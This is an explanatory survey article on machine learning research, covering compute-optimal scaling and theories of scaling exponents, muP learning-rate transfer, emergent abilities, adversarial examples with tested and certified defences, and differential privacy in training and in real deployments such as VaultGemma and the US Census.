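The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up in further checks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that Hoffmann's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 under every interpretation. Adding a constant to every count, or subtracting one, mattered more, because it made the best ratio change with the compute budget. Leaving out the embeddings has roughly this effect. The ratio still does not suit every case. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which the best ratio was lower for better data, and a developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, since it costs less to run.

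The power laws themselves held up fairly well. The mistake was extrapolating an exponent measured on small models, which for about two years led developers to build models too large for their training data.

### Theories of the exponents

Kaplan and colleagues hoped for a theory that would explain the scaling laws the way statistical mechanics explains thermodynamics. Most of the candidate theories that Simon and colleagues list attribute the power law to the data. For example, predicting text may require a huge number of separate skills whose frequencies follow a power law, so that each increase in scale lets a model learn rarer ones. None of these theories yet predicts the exponents reliably.

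Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, give a reason to doubt that scaling laws require a power law in the data. They trained small transformers to predict random walks on a random network of 8,000 points. Neither the walks nor the network contained a power law, but the loss still followed power laws in model size and amount of data, which fitted much better than exponential curves. They also criticise Hoffmann's formula, which often fits worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support.

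The most successful prediction so far is in Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. The theory covers the case where data are the bottleneck, and it starts from how far back in a text a model can usefully look:

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β).
2. In a dataset of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations has a size of about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
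3. Knowing the previous n tokens makes the next one easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as n^(−γ).
4. If the model quickly learns to use everything within its range, its loss approaches the floor as P^(−γ/(2β)).

(This β is unrelated to the one in Hoffmann's formula.) For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times the data should extend the usable range 3.7-fold and cut the excess loss by about 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions matched the measured learning curves within the margins of error, without any fitting to those curves.

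This is a real prediction of an exponent, but developers could not yet use it for planning. Cagnetta and colleagues couldn't measure γ from the text alone and had to estimate it from trained models. The formula gives the slope of the curve but not its height, and it does not cover model size or compute. In the experiments, the usable range was only a few tens of tokens, while current models can take in more than 100,000. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives a power law for model size from word frequencies, but for a toy model that predicts each token only from the one before it.

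### A learning rate from infinite-width theory

Choosing a learning rate is hard because the best value changes with the size of the model. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the best rate for an ordinary image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten as its layers widened from 256 neurons to 8,192. The widest network trained very badly or not at all at the rate that was best for the narrowest.

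Adam's first step changes a neuron's output more when the neuron has more inputs, because the effects of the weight changes add up. Suppose a neuron has n inputs, each of size about 1, and random starting weights of size about 1/√n. The products of inputs and weights mostly cancel, so the output is also about 1. Adam's first step then moves every weight by the learning rate η. These changes all push the output in the same direction, so it changes by about ηn. If η is 0.001, the output changes by 0.26 with 256 inputs but by 8.2 with 8,192, which is much larger than the original output.

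Dividing η by the width for these weights keeps the change the same at every size. This is the central rule of maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which also shrinks the starting weights of the last layer and adjusts a few other settings. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out which ways of scaling the settings keep training stable as the width goes to infinity. All the useful ones lead to either the "lazy" regime of the neural tangent kernel or the "rich" regime, and μP is the one that lets internal features change the most.

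This theory led directly to a practical method. If the best settings stay the same as the width grows, a developer can tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used its settings to train a 350-million-parameter version of BERT, an early Google language model. The larger model beat BERT's published results, and the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT once. They then tuned a 40-million-parameter model, used its settings to train a large one, and beat the published results of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. That tuning took 7% as much compute as the training run. Beating published results is weak evidence, since the original developers may have tuned their models poorly. The image classifier is a cleaner test. Under μP, its best learning rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192.

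Many openly documented language models have used variants of the method, and the GPT-4 report cites the 2022 paper, according to Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*. But they also found that the theory's main assumption fails soon after training begins.

The calculation above assumes that changes in the weights line up with the neuron's inputs. This holds when each update uses a single example. In a large batch, the update for one example also includes contributions from all the others. Each of these is weaker by a factor of about √n, but together they dominate once the batch is much larger than the width. In the language models that Kosson and colleagues trained, a batch held about a million tokens and no layer had more than 6,144 inputs. The alignment soon stopped depending on width in the way μP assumes. From then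 on, wide and narrow networks needed steps of the same size relative to their weights, so μP's reduction for wide networks was wrong.

The method still works because of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step of AdamW. In the long run, the size of a step relative to the weights depends on √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. For a network 16 times as wide, μP divides η by 16, which would make the relative steps four times too small. Several groups had found by experiment that learning rates transfer well only if λ is multiplied by 16. This keeps ηλ constant and cancels μP's reduction, except early in training, when the reduction acts like a longer warmup. Kosson and colleagues got good transfer in some runs by dropping μP and using a stronger warmup instead, though this needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. *Tensor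 Programs V* had listed weight decay among the settings that the method does not transfer.

Other work suggests that weight decay matters less. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), some very stable set-ups transferred reliably without it, and weight decay alone could not fix an unstable one. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which μP helps mainly early in training. Simon and colleagues add that a theory of infinite width cannot predict how quickly the best settings stabilise as real networks get wider, and transfer is only useful if this happens quickly. The rule came from theory, but no theorem guarantees that a learning rate copied from a small model will be close to the best one for a large model. The evidence that the rule works on real models comes from experiments.

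### Predictable loss and less predictable abilities

Loss is an average over many tokens, so a good forecast of it can leave out what a developer most wants to know. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, a difference of just over 1%. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher. The scaling law provides no way to predict that gap in scores from the gap in loss. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide qualitative changes in ability, just as smooth economic growth does not show which inventions produced it.

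In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described many such changes, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Emergence* (2025) recounts that their test cases were tasks on which models did no better than chance up to a certain scale, then did much better than chance. If abilities do appear this way, tests on small models can't show what a larger one will do, which matters a great deal when the ability is dangerous.

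Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the sudden jumps in models' scores come from the choice of metric. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-token answer only if every token is right. If its chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, and errors are independent, its score goes from about 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The model improved steadily, but a graph of its scores shows a sudden leap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same contrast in the published results, where accuracy jumps while the probabilities models give to the right tokens improve smoothly.

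This explains how a jump can appear without any sudden change inside the model, but the jump can still matter. A program with one wrong token may not run, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. That score is also hard to forecast, even when the underlying trend is smooth. A developer who expects 90% accuracy per token and gets 95% will see a score of 60% instead of 35%. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that whether a jump is real depends on what counts as mastering the task as well as on the mathematical form of the metric.

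Some researchers still think that models change abruptly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in small models and likens them to the jumps in large ones. That makes real transitions more plausible, but it doesn't establish that any particular jump in a large model was one. Another view is that emergent abilities are by-products of more gradual changes. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the argument that larger models get predictably better at using examples in the prompt, and that further training to follow instructions accounts for some of the remaining abilities. It also points out that some studies call an ability emergent just because nobody trained the model for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly.

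*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also covers work by Du and colleagues, who define emergence by a model's loss instead of its size. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Scaling laws predict loss, so a developer who knew the loss at which an ability appears could use them to work out the compute needed to reach it. For a new ability, though, nobody knows that threshold until some model has crossed it.

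## Adversarial examples: tested defences and proved ones

Scaling laws describe average performance, but an attacker looks for the worst case. In 2013 two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, showed that a tiny, deliberate change to an input can make a classifier mislabel it, even if the classifier labelled the original correctly. In a photograph, the change can be too small to see. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that such changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance, so an ordinary test set is unlikely to include them. Some defences rest on experiments and others on proofs, so the two can be compared directly.

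Any claim about a defence depends on its threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. In a common threat model for images, the attacker has full knowledge of the network and can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the full range.

### Explanations of the weakness

Szegedy's group first suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear, with small pockets of wrong answers that ordinary data almost never reach. In support, they calculated large upper limits on how much each layer could magnify a change to its input. If each of eight layers can multiply a change by up to 5, the whole network might multiply it by up to 390,625. But this is only an upper limit, because the layers may not all reach their maximum for the same change.

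In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy argued instead that the networks were vulnerable because they were too linear. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, each weight has size 0.1, and each number can change by 8/255. Changes with random signs mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.17. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 9.6. Goodfellow and colleagues found that altering images in a single step based on this idea made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, although they allowed changes larger than 8/255. Altered images also often fooled networks other than the one they were made for, which would be surprising if each network had its own pockets of adversarial examples.

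As a third explanation, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that people can't see and small changes can reverse. To test this, they altered each training image in CIFAR-10 so that a network mistook it for the next class in the dataset's list of ten. They then relabelled the images to match, so every dog was labelled "frog", though a person would still clearly see a dog. A new network trained only on these images classified about 44% of ordinary test images correctly. It would have got nearly all of them wrong if it had learned from the visible content.

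This is strong evidence that some adversarial changes contain useful patterns, but not that all do. In a published discussion of the paper, Preetum Nakkiran constructed changes that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. The second and third explanations can both be true, since the second is about how small changes add up and the third is about why a network gives weight to the patterns those changes alter.

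### Defences that hid the weakness

Most attacks on a known network use its gradient to find small changes to the input that raise the loss. A defence that makes the gradient useless can therefore pass a standard test while leaving the network as fragile as before.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed without proof to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Some included a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness that made any single gradient misleading, and others used computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers built attacks that worked around these obstacles within each defence's own threat model. Six of the seven defences failed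 completely and the other failed partly.

One of the six defences resized and padded each image at random. Its developers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a more thorough one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used an attack that accounted for all the random variations, and accuracy fell to zero.

Another defence, thermometer encoding, was based on the linearity explanation. To make the network less linear, it replaced each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its developers reported 50% accuracy under attack, or 80% when they combined it with adversarial training, a method described below. Athalye and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 30%, and adversarial training alone did better than 30%. The failure doesn't refute the linearity explanation, since the layers after the encoding may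 have stayed nearly linear. But a defence based on that explanation had passed its developers' own tests by disrupting the attack.

Some of the warning signs are easy to check. A multi-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one. An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should always succeed, so if it fails, the test is faulty.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training was the main survivor. In the version that Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed, the computer looks for a harmful change to each training image and then trains the network on the altered image. The aim is to find parameters θ that minimise

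average over examples of [largest loss(x + δ, y; θ) over allowed changes δ]

The computer can only approximate the largest loss. It finds a harmful change, but not necessarily the worst one, so the method provides no guarantee. Even so, Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the developers' claims. On CIFAR-10 the network kept 47% accuracy under attack, while several of the other defences fell to 9% or less on the same images. The ninth defence, a variant of adversarial training, also roughly matched its developers' claim, but that claim was only 16% accuracy against changes half as large.

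The developers had already run the checks that would have exposed a hidden gradient, which probably explains why their claims held up better than the others. However, the method was hard to use on large image collections at the time, and training against one kind of change gave limited protection against others.

Adversarial training makes networks less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. In the largest group, 98 models for CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images averaged 7.6 percentage points lower than for ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The most robust model in that group scored 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

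### Proving that an answer cannot change

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier out of an existing one and comes with a proof. The computer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the original classifier label them, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The winner then cannot change if the image moves by less than

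r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) credits the formula to a 2019 paper by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so r is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

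The radius r is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 can change one number by 0.64 or all of them by about 3/255.

The proof works because moving the image slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same small amount, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Moving the image a distance s cannot lower the winner's probability below Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ) or raise the runner-up's above Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + s/σ). In the example, a move of 0.3 leaves the winner with at least 75% and the runner-up with at most 25%. At 0.64 both limits reach 50% and the guarantee ends. These limits hold however the original classifier behaves, so the proof applies even to large networks that nobody understands.

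In practice the computer has to estimate the probabilities by counting votes, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label and the developer accepts a 0.1% risk of error, the votes establish only that pA is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to 1.23 when σ = 0.5. Delattre and colleagues found that some earlier work had divided the permitted risk incorrectly among the classes, which undermined its stated confidence. The guarantee also covers only the vote, and the original classifier remains as fragile as before.

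Another approach is to build a network that cannot magnify changes in its input by much. Its Lipschitz constant, L, is the most that its scores can move per unit of change in the input. If the top score exceeds the second by a margin M, the label cannot change within a straight-line distance of M/(L√2). With L = 1 and a margin of 0.9, this distance is again about 0.64. The certificate requires only one run of the network and no sampling, but every layer must stay within the limit. The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at distances comparable to those for older image networks.

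These networks used to be small, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled an attention-free design to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, one version labelled 41.0% of unaltered images correctly. For 22.4% of images, the label was correct and provably would not change if the image were altered by a distance of up to 1.

### Tested and certified accuracy

The most common benchmark allows each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by at most 8/255. Randomised smoothing is better suited to limits on straight-line distance, and the leading certified results on this benchmark use other methods. One of these is interval arithmetic, which passes a range of values through each layer instead of a single number. If a and b each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2a − b lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If the lowest possible score for the right class exceeds the highest possible score for every other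 class, no allowed change can alter the answer.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a student network using interval arithmetic and guidance from an adversarially trained teacher of the same design. The table compares the student and teacher with SortNet, the best certified network in their comparison, and with the most robust model in Bunzel's survey. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four.

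| Network | Unaltered images | Correct under attack | Correct and certified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust adversarially trained model | 93.6% | 75.28% | – | Bunzel |
| SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz design | 54.84% | – | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% | Melis and colleagues |

A network's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy, which a better proof might raise, and its tested accuracy, which a better attack might lower. The student's is therefore between 35.84% and 36.69%, while the teacher's could be anywhere from about 0% to 41.99%. The verification software could not certify any of the first ten images it tried on the teacher within 1,000 seconds.

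The best tested model would probably still be the better choice for most purposes. A future attack would have to make it wrong on about 35 more images in every 100 before SortNet did better, and SortNet gets almost half of the unaltered images wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ in size and design. The student and teacher are more closely matched, and the certifiable network was almost 20 points less accurate on unaltered images.

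Researchers rely heavily on trial and error even when training certified networks. Melis and colleagues report that training with loose interval bounds has consistently given better results than training with more precise bounds, although one would expect the opposite. The leading methods now train on a mixture of attacks and interval bounds that is not a valid upper limit on the worst-case loss. This doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because separate software checks the finished network.

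### Attacks outside the threat model

A certificate covers only the changes its threat model allows. The distance of 0.64 in the smoothing example allows every pixel value to change by about 3/255. The CIFAR-10 benchmark allows changes of 8/255, which can add up to a distance of 1.74. An image could therefore have a valid smoothing certificate and still be misclassified after an attack that the benchmark allows.

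Other attacks don't fit this kind of limit. Rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixel values by large amounts while leaving it easy to recognise. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that such changes usually fall outside the certificate, as do attacks that tamper with a model during training. Proposals to prove whole AI systems safe face a harder version of this problem, because harm is much harder to define than a limit on distance.

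### A stable answer can be wrong

Cullen and colleagues' central objection is that a certificate shows an answer is stable, not that it is correct. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class a probability of 0.75. Every image would get a certificate, and most of the answers could be wrong. An adversarial example can also get a certificate if it lies far enough inside the region where the classifier gives the wrong answer.

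A certificate still gives the user useful information. If the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.64, and the user knows that no attacker could have moved it farther than that, then the user knows that the original image would have received the same label and the attack has not changed the answer. But the classifier may have been wrong about the original, and in practice the user may not know how far an attacker could have moved it.

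Stable wrong answers are common. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports an ImageNet experiment in which randomised smoothing certified the labels of 70.06% of images within a distance of 0.14. The label was both certified and correct for 56.08% of images, so about one in five certified labels was wrong.

A certified answer can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is both correct and certified. Measuring this requires knowing the right answers, which is possible for a test set but not for new images in use. Brau and colleagues, who work on certified networks, write that no current method comes close to certifying correctness in use.

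### Rounding errors

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round most numbers. For example, standard 64-bit arithmetic gives 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. If rounding makes a certified radius slightly too large, an adversarial example may lie just inside it.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for adversarial examples within certified radii. A linear classifier should have none, because an exact formula gives the distance to the nearest input with a different label. They found violations for over 50% of random linear classifiers when they measured the size of each change with ordinary computer arithmetic. Rounding can make a change appear smaller than it is, so they also ran a stricter test that counted only changes whose true size was within the radius. The rate then fell to about 5%.

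Neural networks were tested only by the looser standard. On an ordinary network that classified handwritten digits, verification software wrongly approved 15.83% of the adversarial examples found. For randomised smoothing, the rate reached 21%, although the stated risk of error was 0.1%.

Many of the rounding errors were tiny. If an answer changes just inside a radius of 0.64 instead of just outside it, the guarantee is false, but the user is hardly less safe. But errors can also be large when a calculation has many steps or involves extreme values. Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a small safety margin does not always work, by constructing a linear classifier that failed even 0.1 inside its certified radius. Software that protects personal data has had similar bugs despite correct proofs.

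Their repair also uses interval arithmetic. The computer replaces each number with a range, rounds the ends outwards, and reports the lower end of the final range as the radius. They proved that this restores the guarantee if every operation has a version that handles ranges correctly. The repair reduced their attack's success rate to zero on random linear classifiers, but they did not test it on neural networks.

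### The reply, and cheaper certificates

Defenders of certification can reply that partial protection is better than none, and that current users are specialists who understand the limits. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate can improve security, but they fear that the word "guarantee" will lead less expert users to neglect other precautions. They also argue that developers should restrict access to certificates, because attackers who can see them learn where not to look for adversarial examples.

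Brau and colleagues argue for proofs because tests give no information about changes that nobody has tried, and theirs is the stronger case. The failures of 2018 support it. Six of the nine tested defences fell to cleverer attacks within their threat models, which cannot happen to a correctly implemented certificate. The critics mainly object to what people infer from a certificate, and this does not affect the mathematics.

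The computation required is another obstacle. In the ImageNet experiment, randomised smoothing ran the network 2,000 times per image, with 50 runs to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. Zargarbashi and colleagues replaced the 1,950 runs with one, using a check calibrated on a sample of unlabelled images. With this check, 56.11% of images passed, compared with 70.06% under the full procedure. When they ran the full procedure on the images that failed, the share rose to 72.35%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

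The check that takes less computation gives a weaker guarantee. On average, at most 5% of future images will pass the check even though an attack has changed their label. Because this limit applies only to the average, the false approvals could all fall on one kind of image. The original images must also come from the same source as the calibration sample, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can choose which image to start from.

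## Differential privacy

In privacy research the proof came before practical use, whereas in adversarial robustness proofs came after years of broken defences. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition now called differential privacy, along with a method that provably met it. The first real system to use differential privacy appeared in 2008.

### Anonymised data that identified people

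Organisations used to protect people in a dataset by deleting names and other obvious identifiers, but comparing the data with other records could still identify people. In the 1990s Massachusetts gave researchers the hospital records of state employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney bought a voter roll, matched dates of birth, sexes and postcodes, and found the governor's records. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings with subscribers' names replaced by numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a few ratings with approximate dates were usually enough to single out a subscriber, and they matched two subscribers to public reviews on another site.

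Publishing only totals can also reveal private information. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, gives the example of a town with one brewery and one bottling company, where an agency publishes only their combined number of employees. If the total is 50 and the brewery, a public company, reports 38 staff (invented numbers), anyone can work out that the bottler has 12. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Nissim proved a general version of this problem, showing that an attacker can reconstruct nearly all of a dataset if an organisation answers too many questions about it too accurately.

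The US Census Bureau found the same weakness in its statistics. From 1990 to 2010 it relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges details between randomly chosen records. Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau then realised individual records were fairly easy to reconstruct from its published statistics.

### The definition

A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

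Pr[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in S] + δ

For example, a survey might ask people whether they have taken an illegal drug. Each person tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has taken the drug says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says it with probability 1/4. Changing the true answer makes either reply at most three times as likely, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero. Researchers can still estimate how many people have taken the drug. The share who say "yes" is 1/4 plus half the true share, so if 40% say "yes", about 30% have taken the drug.

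The guarantee means that any consequence of the release would have been almost as likely without a given person's record. This holds even if an attacker knows every other record and has unlimited computing power. But the guarantee doesn't stop anyone from learning about a person from other people's data. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can charge a smoker more whether or not that smoker took part.

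The δ term allows rare failures. A procedure that publishes the full record of one person chosen at random from a million satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001, so δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people.

Privacy losses add up across releases. If one release has ε = 1 and another has ε = 2, their combined ε is at most 3, which is why researchers speak of a privacy budget.

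### What ε means

If δ is small enough to ignore, one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. This factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8. The table shows what this allows an attacker trying to find out whether someone is in the data.

| ε | Largest change in probability | Highest success rate, starting from 50% | Strongest suspicion, starting from 10% |
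|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88.1% | 45.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 99.7% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may do much worse. At ε = 8, though, the proof rules out almost nothing.

### Training a network privately

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) made it practical for deep networks. Each step goes as follows:

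1. Choose a random batch of training examples and compute a separate gradient for each.
2. Clip the gradients, so that any gradient longer than a fixed limit C shrinks to length C.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Update the parameters with the noisy total, and add the step's privacy cost to the running sum.

With a clipping threshold of C = 1, gradients of length 0.5, 3 and 40 are scaled to lengths 0.5, 1 and 1. The third example can no longer dominate the update, and the added noise hides whether it was included.

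Thousands of training steps would quickly use up the privacy budget if their privacy losses were simply added, so the guarantee depends heavily on how the total is calculated. For one set of 40,000 steps, the best earlier method gave ε = 24.22, while the 2016 paper's method gave 2.55. This lowered the limit on how much a probability could change from a factor of about 33 billion to about 13, although the training was the same.

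### Budgets in real deployments

Researchers have recommended values of ε around 1, according to NIST, the US standards agency, but deployments often use higher values. Desfontaines gives examples in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*.

| Use | ε | What the guarantee protects |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's map of US broadband use | 0.2 | A user |
| Google's reports on movement during the pandemic | 2.64 | A user's data for one day |
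| Apple's count of popular emojis | 4 | A user's data for one day |
| OnTheMap, the Census Bureau's commuting data | 8.6 | A person |
| Apple's discovery of new words | 16 | A user's data for one day |
| LinkedIn's audience statistics | 34.9 | A user's data for one month, against one analyst |

The last column matters as much as ε. Apple's emoji count has a lower ε than OnTheMap, but the limit applies to one day, and adding it up over 30 days gives a total of up to 120. Google has disclosed even less about one Android system, describing its ε as "in the hundreds" without giving the number or the unit. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that ε values span a wider range in industry than in academic research, and that companies are not open enough about them.

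Developers choose large values of ε because smaller values require more noise, which reduces accuracy. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) notes that exceeding 91% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with DP-SGD currently requires settings for which ε can be over 100 million.

Complaints about accuracy have ended the best-known deployment. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order of 4 June, bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistics. The agencies must instead make figures less detailed or, as a last resort, withhold them. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban covers new products, including the 2030 Census, but not the 2020 data already published.

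Desfontaines concedes that the 2020 figures were less accurate than those from 2010, but points out that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data more useful than the other options that stopped the reconstruction attack. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, add that the Bureau's own simulated attacks had shown that the older methods were insufficient. The order's critics have the better case, because it leaves the Bureau's legal duty of confidentiality in place but removes the only method that puts a limit on the risk.

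### A privately trained language model

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google language model that was, at its release, the largest openly available model trained with differential privacy from the start. The model's privacy guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Private training needs huge batches to keep the added noise from overwhelming the gradient. In this model, the noise on each parameter is small, but across a billion parameters its total length is about 19,000 times C. Averaging over a batch of about 518,000 examples reduces that to 0.04 times C. With a batch of 1,000 it would be 19 times C, far longer than the average clipped gradient, which cannot exceed C. The developers chose their settings with a scaling law for private training, which forecast the final loss to within 1%.

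The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. A long document may fill several sequences, and some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times. Adding ε across sequences gives text that appears in seven of them an ε of up to 14, which allows a probability to change by a factor of 1.2 million.

The team compared VaultGemma with the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size and with the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019. The scores are percentages.

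| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the right continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma team estimates that private training produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier, but VaultGemma seems to memorise far less. The team gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and detected no exact or near copies of the next 50, whereas every non-private Gemma model produced some.

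Differentially private training reduces factual accuracy more than general fluency. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was trained before the articles existed.

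A smaller experiment trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them. Some loss is unavoidable because the training procedure can't distinguish a rare public fact from a private detail about one person. But the models also replaced the missing facts with false ones, which the privacy guarantee doesn't require.

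### A correct proof and a faulty program

A guarantee for an algorithm applies to a program only if the program implements that algorithm. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Debugging Differential Privacy* on Backpropagation Clipping, a new variant of DP-SGD. Its developers had reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001, about 30 times better than the state of the art.

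The test was a privacy audit. If a program is differentially private, nobody should be able to tell reliably whether a particular example was in its training data. When an attacker guesses "yes", the guess is a true positive if the example was present and a false positive if it was absent. Ignoring δ, the true positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate, or 1.23 times at ε = 0.21.

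Tramèr and colleagues took a digit image, gave it a wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in its corner so that a network would have to memorise it. They trained 100,000 models on the standard dataset and another 100,000 on the same data plus this image. They then guessed that a model had been trained on the image whenever its loss on the image was below 2.64. They made this guess for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it, a ratio of about 28.

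To allow for chance, they used a lower bound of 4.491% for the true positive rate and an upper bound of 0.274% for the false positive rate. The ratio of these bounds is 16.4, and its natural logarithm gives an ε above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. The chance of being wrong was less than one in ten billion. Only 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

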